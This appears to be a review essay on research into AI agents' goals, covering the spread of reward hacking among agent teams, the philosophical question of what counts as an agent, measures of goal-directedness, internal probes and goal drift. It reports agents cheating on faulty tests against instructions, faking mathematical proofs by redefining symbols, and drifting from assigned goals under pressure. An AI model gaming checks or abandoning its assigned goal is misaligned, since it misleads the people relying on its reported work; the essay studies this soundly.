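Agents that all start to behave alike may look unified without being so, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

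Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instructions and model weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the text in the record.

The record could have had this effect by suggesting that cheating was allowed or by showing agents how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. But most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been rejected, which suggests that having a working method in front of them also mattered.

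In larger networks, Vaid gave each of 256 agents six neighbours whose work it could see, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This directly measures how strongly agents influence one another, but agents can influence one another strongly without sharing a goal. The effect also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 submissions on another problem involved cheating.

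The habit of cheating didn't carry over well to new agents either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The tendency seems to have depended mostly on the full conversation.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Then 172 agents saw these cheats, nearly all of which were marked as rejected, and 59 of those agents cheated too. The reviewer and the other agents ran on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, but sharing weights did not give them a common policy on cheating, because each responded to its own role and the text it was given.

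Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This looks more like a standard that it keeps whatever its teammates do. But Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary work.

Honest agents could sometimes stop cheating from spreading. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

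Something similar happened in a group of 100 agents at Google DeepMind working on mathematical proofs. One of them discovered that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others and proposed stricter rules, but they could not remove a proof or block a cheater, so both sides kept using the same library.

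## Which thing would have the goals: the model, the conversation, the character or the whole system

Suppose the household assistant declines a subscription in May because of the limit the family set in January. By then the January conversation is over and the company has replaced the model, but the file of notes is still there. Before we can judge whether an agent has kept its goal, we have to decide which of these is the agent.

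*The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of aspens that share one root system, points out that talking about an AI preserving its goals implies that something has those goals, and that people easily skip identifying what it is. With a human, the answer is obvious. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* devoted a special issue to the question, and its call for papers, *Where Is the AI?*, asks whether "the AI" refers to a set of weights, a running instance with its own context, or a whole arrangement of servers, tools, users and institutions.

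### The candidates

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review most of the options in *Where is the Mind?*. The model is the function that the weights define. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that model. A virtual instance is one model's processing of one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a conversation that can pass from one model to another. A character is the personality that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. We can add the deployed system, which includes the control code and saved notes.

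| Candidate | When a conversation ends | When a new model replaces the old one | When a thousand conversations run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing changes | It goes out of use | One model |
| Physical instance | It continues with other conversations | It ends, even if the hardware stays | As many as there are machines running the model |
| Virtual instance | It ends | It ends | A thousand |
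| Thread | It ends, unless someone resumes it | It continues | A thousand |
| Character in one conversation | It ends | Disputed | At least a thousand |
| Character as a lasting part of the model | It can return in another conversation | It ends | One, if all the conversations bring out the same character |
| Deployed system with memory | It continues | It continues, if the new model uses the memory | One for each separate memory |

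Hardware is the weakest candidate. Successive steps of a conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles other people's conversations at the same time.

Whether an agent has failed can depend on whether we count each conversation or the whole deployed system as the agent. Suppose the notes show 370 dollars committed for the month, and the mother and the son each ask for a 20-dollar subscription in separate conversations at the same time. Each run calculates a total of 390 dollars, which is within the limit, and signs up, so the bills reach 410 and exceed it. If each conversation is an agent, both agents kept to the limit as far as they could tell, but if the deployed system is the agent, it broke its own limit.

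### Chalmers's case for the thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, it has a quasi-desire for a plumber to come if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it wants this. The prefix leaves open whether it has desires in any deeper sense.

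Beckmann and Butlin list five things Chalmers looks for in a candidate. It should process our messages and produce the replies itself, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together and be the ones we ascribe to it when we theorise about it.

The model does badly on this list. It is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, but something in the conversation does change when a plumber cancels. Its behavior also varies too much between conversations to fit a single set of desires. Physical instances don't last through a conversation. A virtual instance usually does, but some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through. If the agent were the virtual instance, the mother would then be talking to a new agent while still discussing the same tap. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread,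 a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. This objection matters less if we only want to know what has the goals. A bigger difficulty is that a thread normally ends with its conversation, while work on the family's budget continues across dozens of them. We could count the saved notes as part of one long thread, but the thread would then be hard to distinguish from the deployed system.

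### Birch's objection and two replies

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that nothing persists through a conversation with an AI in the way users imagine. He calls the impression of a lasting companion or assistant the "persisting interlocutor illusion". In his words, "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event" (quoted in Keeling and Street, 2026, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*). These steps may take place in different data centres, and Birch thinks that only the text connects them.

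Keeling and Street reply that the comparison with doctors leaves out the weights. If the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, it would be much more plausible that the first doctor's mental life had continued. Two runs of one model are alike in this way because they use the same weights. Keeling and Street concede that this reply doesn't cover conversations that switch from one model to another.

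Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking inside the model. As a language model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use through a mechanism called attention. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 80 layers with 8 attention heads each. The step at token 101 therefore draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to the 100 earlier tokens, and each connection carries 128 numbers.

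Some of a model's internal activations work like intentions. When asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. Nothing in the text before that line showed this plan.

If the conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds almost identical stored numbers from the transcript. A different model has to build its own. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model's numbers might lead to "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

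Beckmann and Butlin are right that more than text connects the steps of a conversation. But their argument is stronger against a shared plan for a rhyme than against a shared budget. They expect a new model to form similar representations of a conversation's topic, and it could presumably do the same for a budget stated in the transcript.

Birch's description is nearly correct between separate runs. The assistant's Friday run starts from a few lines of text that Monday's run saved, and the numbers stored during Monday's run are gone. Compaction has a similar effect within a long job. Anyone who thinks one agent has kept to the budget since January has to accept that a goal can persist through text.

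### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street do accept this, at least within a conversation. They think Birch is wrong to look for the character inside a model. On their view, it emerges from the exchange between the user and one or more models, as each side predicts the other and makes itself predictable, and the context records the result. A change of hardware or model therefore need not end the character.

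The argument that characters are real starts from Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is a regularity that allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, a shape called a glider travels across the grid. The squares themselves don't move, but tracking the glider is the efficient way to predict the grid. Similarly, nobody could feasibly predict a conversation from the user's neurons and the model's calculations. We can predict it well by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the character, and for Dennett that is enough for the character to have them.

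This does not make every fictional character real. In an example from Keeling and Street, two friends, Roberta and Callum, play the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict from the Queen's intolerance that she will snap at Cadenza. But the players' minds alone provide a simpler and more reliable explanation, so the Queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street deny that conversations with language models have an equally good explanation without the character. For instance, they reject the suggestion that the model, like Roberta, has a mind of its own and merely plays a mindless assistant.

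They present their case as plausible, not proved, and don't try to show that Dennett's theory is true. Their case also fits conversations better than it fits much of what an AI agent does. When an internet bill triggers a run at three in the morning, no user is taking part. The goal of staying under 400 dollars may still predict what happens, but an exchange between a user and a model can't sustain that goal during the run.

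### Characters inside the model

Experiments suggest that characters also have a basis inside the model. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Pushing the activity along one of them changes the model's behavior in almost every context.

Beckmann and Butlin report a 2026 experiment, in which they both took part, where Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. With the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil character, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. This suggests that the preferences depend on the character, and gives no sign of a fixed set of preferences underneath.

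Beckmann and Butlin also tested what sustains a character. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drawn it into a mystical character, Aura. They then shifted the stored numbers for Aura's earlier replies about 15% toward the ordinary assistant, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The result comes from one model and they describe it as preliminary, but it shows that the same transcript can continue as different characters. This counts against the view that the character is located entirely in the conversation.

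Beckmann and Butlin draw two possible views from this research. On the instance-persona view, an agent is one character in one virtual instance, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two agents in succession. The second would start with access to the first one's beliefs and plans, which they consider a drawback of the view. On the model-persona view, the agent is the machinery in the model that produces a given character wherever it appears. If a user lost an account and got Aura to reappear in a new conversation, it would be the same Aura.

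The model-persona view would make the helpful assistant in every household one agent, with one set of tendencies but a different budget in each home. Beckmann and Butlin compare conflicting beliefs in different conversations to a person's different beliefs at different times, and we could treat the budgets the same way. The view also requires characters to have clear boundaries inside the model. The evidence for such boundaries is still partial, and the main study that mapped the space of characters covered 275 roles in three open models.

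### An agent that no longer answered to its name

In February 2026, a user greeted a personal agent called Paul, and it replied as if Paul were somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the cause and then studied it experimentally. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with a version of OpenClaw, which periodically activated it with a "heartbeat", an automatic prompt to check whether anything needed doing.

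The agent lost the character because of a software fault. The control code included Paul's description in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) when a session started, but left it out when the session resumed. In one recorded session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while all 21 earlier messages stayed in the context. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated heartbeats gradually weakened the character, but the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept the description in the system prompt, even when the test replayed the original conversation.

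The main experiment compared sessions with and without the fault, after 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was writing through the chat service Discord, or included the code for "nothing to report" in its reply. Follow-up tests replaced the heartbeats with a conversation or restored the description.

| Paul's description in the system prompt | What came before the user's message | Failures |
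|---|---|---|
| Present on every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Only on the first turn | 1 heartbeat | 10 of 10 |
| Only on the first turn | 3 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| Only on the first turn | 7 heartbeats | 7 of 10 |
| Only on the first turn | 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| Only on the first turn | A conversation with a person, full of details about Paul | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
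| Missing, then restored for the user's message | Heartbeats | 0 of 10 |

The loss often didn't show in ordinary conversation. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, all ten agents without the description replied normally, but when asked directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude. In other sessions, the user contradicted the confused agent, and 13 of 37 went back to ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the description did. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme behind these figures after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

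Fraile Navarro lists several limits of the study. It covers one family of models, one set of control code and one kind of fault. The heartbeats came in quick succession, not over days. The conversation that preserved Paul involved a person, unlike a heartbeat, and also contained much more about Paul, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The study also assumes that asking an agent who it is reveals which identity it is acting from.

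This last assumption matters most for the question of goals. Some of the agents clearly dropped Paul's duties. When the user tried to correct one of them, it dismissed the attempt as a conversation with Paul that was "not for me". But the study didn't test whether the agents that chatted normally while calling themselves Claude would have kept Paul's promises, which they might have done despite using the wrong name.

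How to describe what happened also depends on which candidate counts as the agent. The weights and the thread stayed the same, so on Chalmers's view the user was talking to one entity throughout, and it changed what it called itself. If the agent is the character, the user greeted Paul and a different agent answered.

### A new model with the old notes

Now suppose the company replaces the model behind the household assistant in June. The notes, the task list, access to the bank account and the 400-dollar limit all carry over. The accounts disagree about whether the family still has the same agent:

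| Account | Same agent after the change? |
|---|---|
| The agent is the model | No |
| The agent is a virtual instance | No, and each new conversation was already a new agent |
| The agent is a thread (Chalmers) | Yes, if the new model takes over an open conversation; unclear if it starts from the notes |
| Nothing persists (Birch) | No, and there was no lasting agent before June either |
| The agent is a character in a conversation (Keeling and Street) | It can be, if the same beliefs and goals go on predicting that conversation |
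| The agent is a character in an instance or a model (Beckmann and Butlin) | No, however similar the new character is |
| The agent is an organised set of memories, beliefs and goals (Yoshizawa and Kanai) | Yes, to the extent that these are similar and still guide decisions in the same way |

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) gives the last answer, a functional self that combines memories of its past, a picture of itself, goals, and a way of treating all these as its own. A new assistant with the same friendly manner but none of the notes would only resemble the old one. An assistant that kept the notes but stopped using them would not be the same either. If the company restored a backup from April, the family would get April's assistant back, without anything it had learned since.

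This account suggests a practical test. In the first week after the change, a plumber offers the 30-dollar maintenance plan again. The new model may state the 400-dollar limit correctly when asked and then accept the plan even though it breaks that limit. The notes would have survived, but the goal would no longer guide the assistant's choices. Yoshizawa and Kanai also propose changing only whose commitment a note records. The family could replace "I agreed to keep the bills under 400 dollars" with "The previous assistant agreed to keep the bills under 400 dollars" and see whether the assistant's choices change. Paul's case gives some reason to think they might.

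Yoshizawa and Kanai have not run these tests, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to measure how similar two sets of memories and goals are. Their standard of sameness is a definition, so an experiment can only show whether it is useful. Still, their account fits the case of the family's budget better than the others do, because the limit exists only in the deployed system.

By contrast, a tendency from training, such as favouring the option that is quickest to arrange, may disappear in June even though every note survives. An investigator looking for such goals should study the model and its characters, and compare many households. The call for papers from Inquiry raises the possibility that people will have to stipulate the boundaries of AI systems for some purposes, as they do for companies. The family can reasonably treat the deployed system as their agent, since it holds their instructions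 and spends their money, but they should recheck its behaviour whenever the model changes.

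## Whether language models use their abilities for the goal they are given

Suppose the family asks the household assistant for the cheapest reliable plumber in town. It gets two quotes and books the cheaper plumber, although a third would have charged 40 dollars less. Perhaps the assistant can't keep track of more than two quotes. Or perhaps it compares ten quotes well when that is its only task, but stops at two when it also has to make a booking. The family loses 40 dollars either way, but they need a more capable model in the first case, while a different instruction might be enough in the second.

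Researchers disagree about whether behaviour alone is enough to tell if a system can't achieve a goal or isn't fully pursuing it. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, and isn't designed to make this distinction. It may give the same score to a skilled system that does half of what it could and a weak system that does all it can. Some researchers think behaviour is enough if experimenters also test what the system is able to do. Others want to look inside the system as well, partly because a system with hidden goals could fail a test on purpose.

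### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]).

R is the result on the task, where higher is better, and E is the average. R_actual is the model's result, R_random is the result of random actions, and R_full is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

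In an example with invented numbers, two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. Model A measures blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, so its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67. Model B measures less accurately and could reach only 16 cm, but it averages 16 cm, so it scores 1. Model B is therefore more goal-directed, even though model A builds taller towers.

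The real experiments also used blocks, in a simulated world that the models controlled through text commands. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
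| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building the towers requested |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

To estimate R_full for the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which added errors drawn from that record to the true heights of a set of blocks and built a tower from the two that seemed tallest. The average true height of these towers is the estimate of R_full, the height that the model's measuring ability should allow.

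Each reading of a block's height was typically off by about 10%, so repeated measurements helped a lot. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm, comparing one reading of each identifies the taller block about 66% of the time. Comparing the averages of nine readings of each raises this to about 89%.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 30 random seeds for each task and three to five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached it.

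Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when only estimating a height. This alone is weak evidence that the models weren't pursuing the goal, because a block that is clearly too short doesn't need more measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, measured the two tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower. But most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers.

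Longer context didn't fully explain why the models were worse at measuring during the whole task. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

The results also show how the score differs from performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building the towers requested, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so it got a low score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because it made about as many as its results on separate tests predicted.

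### Encouragement and competing goals

Encouragement might help a model that isn't using its full ability. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and its towers improved, though they remained well below what its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five older models, including GPT-4o. Describing a task as pointless reliably lowered the quality of the work, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects.

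These effects show that the same model can do better or worse without any change in its abilities. They don't show that the whole remaining gap comes from models not pursuing the goal. Judging when an estimate is good enough for a larger plan is also an ability, and a test in which the model only estimates one block's height may not measure it. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task, which makes poor planning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

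A low score may also come from a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The assistant that stopped after two quotes may have been pursuing speed effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that goals can compete and say they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, but left them out of the results because they often made up the environment's responses. Later studies of newer models use different tasks.

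### Newer models and missing information

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models ask for the information they need. In one of its 43 planning tasks, a model schedules rides for two vehicles. Another language model plays the person it works for, who knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best schedule, and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't. Neither fact is in the scheduling model's records. The simulated person answers only specific questions, so asking about "any other constraints" reveals nothing.

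Each plan gets a loss from 0 (the best possible plan) to 1 (a plan that nobody could carry out). Tang and colleagues compared each model's first plan with the plan it made when it had all the facts from the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
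| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could plan much better than they did, and they fell short mostly because of facts they never learned. Asking more questions didn't always help. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each time but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Apart from GLM-5.3 Flash, which learned almost nothing, the models learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than similar facts that made no difference.

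The comparison shows that current models can plan well with complete information, but not that they can identify which questions matter, so it doesn't establish that they fail to use their abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol asked plenty of questions and may have chosen them badly. Failure to pursue the goal better explains the result for GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked hardly any questions even though its instructions stated that its first plan would count. Experimenters could settle this by giving each model a list of possible questions and having it pick the ones that could change the plan. If a model picked well but didn't ask those questions during the task, lack of ability would not explain its failure to ask them.

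Agents also act too early in other settings. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini agents on each of two benchmarks, one with household tasks and one with tasks in everyday apps. The agent acted without ever getting the information it needed in 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures.

### Purposeful behaviour without the assigned goal

An agent can also seem to pursue a goal when the context is guiding it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, stopped agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their earlier actions and current situation, and the prompt allowed them to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science laboratory and 95% in an online shop.

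In the household, how often GPT-5.6-Sol acted depended heavily on the context. It acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious, such as putting an object it had picked up on the shelf next to it, compared with 29% when it still had to choose between objects or places.

Carrying on without the task might be a reasonable guess, since the earlier actions contain clues about it. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a different one that made the original next action wrong. As they trained small open models on recorded examples of successful behaviour, the models became more likely in most settings to take the original action anyway. One model correctly repeated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Because Liu and colleagues trained these models themselves,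 the results are evidence about a risk of such training, not about GPT-5.6-Sol.

A high score from Everitt and colleagues' formula could therefore come partly from a context that leads a capable model through the right steps. Experimenters could check this by keeping the blocks the same and asking for the shortest tower instead of the tallest.

A higher score is not always better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer and found that they put the goal ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability in about 81% of cases on average. Everitt and colleagues themselves point out that making money is good, but not by fraud. Similarly, a household assistant that got the bills under $400 by lying to the electricity company would get a perfect score for the result.

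### Looking for goals inside a model

One early attempt to detect goal-directedness inside a network used a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

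G(π) = P(π | chosen for a reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

If half the examples come from each method and the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having been chosen for a reward, then G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In small simulated environments, one of the best clues was that policies chosen for a reward stayed in the same state less often.

Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text and others from only one. A classifier could tell these copies apart by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. The researchers meant learning from one token to resemble pursuing a rare, distant reward, but the analogy is weak because predicting a single token doesn't require a model to work towards anything. The classifier detected how each copy had been trained, which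 is not the same as detecting a goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through fully visible grid mazes. They also tried mazes with hidden squares, where even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking headed into dead ends it had already seen. They left those mazes out because they couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness in them.

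In the visible mazes, the share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97% on 7 by 7 grids to 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model was following a simple habit, such as preferring to go right.

Some mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key was useless because there was no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door. The distraction was small, since 97% of moves in these mazes were still optimal.

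### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They applied the probes just before the model began its written reasoning and again just before it chose a move.

| What the probe tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is in each square of the maze | 75% correct | 60% correct |
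| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Less than 7.3% |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and all five moves right about 0.1% of the time. Before the model reasoned, the probes recovered a rough map of the maze. They usually identified the goal's square but also marked squares near it, and their top prediction was on average less than two squares from the goal. After the model reasoned, the probes recovered less of the map but more about the next move. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model from representing the maze to choosing an action.

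The map also helps distinguish mistaken beliefs from a failure to pursue the goal. If the map places the goal two squares to the left of its true position, a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on the map. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the map the probe read. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze.

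According to the paper's appendix, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were suboptimal on the probe's map were optimal in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. A model following the probe's map shouldn't have made moves that fitted the real maze so well when the two disagreed. The model probably had better information than the probe could read, so some of the 58% may be coincidence.

Finding a representation of the goal's square inside the model doesn't show that the model is trying to get there. The prompt marks the square with a G, so a model asked to count the walls instead might represent it just as clearly. A useful test would be to tell the model to stay away from G and see what changes inside it.

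### Information that the model doesn't act on

A model can also have the right information but fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model in a similar maze. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into the wall anyway.

They measured such failures by estimating the model's beliefs with probes and its preferences from its moves. The belief-action gap is

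R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)],

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all possible moves, g is the estimated value to the model of the square that a move leads to, and E averages over the places where the model might believe it is. A gap of zero means that the model made the best move by its own estimated beliefs and preferences. When the model had to move without reasoning first, the average gap was 0.47, and after reasoning it fell to 0.27.

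Reasoning therefore seems to help the model act on what it knows. But the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new positions after reasoning and 29% without it. Some of the gap may come from poor estimates of what the model prefers.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's decisions. When they replaced its reasoning with text from a different decision, it usually favoured the move that text had led to. Pushing its internal activity towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a push in a random direction. Arghal and colleagues similarly found that replacing internal activity at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, though replacing it at every layer always did. A probe can therefore find information in a place where changing the internal activity has little effect on behaviour.

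### What past behaviour leaves open

Internal evidence would still be valuable if it worked, because past behaviour leaves much uncertain about what an AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues calculated this uncertainty for their medical AI when it chooses a treatment for the patients on the blood-pressure drug. Its past behaviour shows only that it expects the second treatment to help anywhere from 40 percentage points fewer of these patients than the first to 80 points more, so it could choose either.

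That calculation assumes that the AI's goal is the recovery that doctors measure. If the AI instead has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' in at least 90% of the cases they count as recoveries, the limits widen to 64 and 82 points. If nobody knows how the two ideas are related, both limits become 100 points, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice.

The family could have the same problem with an assistant that has kept their bills low for a year. It might be aiming at low bills or at a low total in its monthly report, and they couldn't tell which until a charge was missing from the report. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a system in several environments narrows the possibilities, so it would help to deliberately test the assistant with charges that don't appear in the report.

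### One goal in one short task

Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four block tasks. In another test, a tower kept falling down and the models could rebuild it or give up. The order was similar there too, except for the Gemini models. The researchers suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the formula doesn't measure unity across tasks, because the assistant with separate jobs for bills and entertainment could score 1 on both.

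The tests don't measure persistence over months either. Most block tasks ended within about 100 steps, and the planning tasks allowed at most 15 messages from the person with the missing facts. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the prompt for every move contained the whole map, including the goal, but none of the earlier moves. The agent didn't have to remember anything between moves, so it couldn't forget its goal.

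## Whether a goal survives a long task

The household assistant has to keep to the 400-dollar limit for months, while emails, special offers and its own earlier decisions pile up in its context. Some researchers suspect that present agents keep a goal only while the text in their context supports it. Others think models are developing lasting goals as they become more capable. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, holds the second view, at least for the best models. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that these models "don't struggle with this anymore", referring to staying coherent over a long run.

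The two views predict different behaviour when an agent's context is full of decisions that served another goal. An agent that holds its goal firmly should return to it, while one that depends on its context should keep making similar decisions.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models for goal drift, a gradual departure from an agent's assigned goal. Each agent managed a portfolio of shares for a fictional fund. Its system prompt set its goal, which was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and a budget, then bought and sold shares. Different shares suited each goal, so the researchers could tell from the purchases which goal the agent was serving.

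They then put the agents under pressure without telling them to change their goals. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were earning more, or receive an email from a pension fund worried about its returns. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

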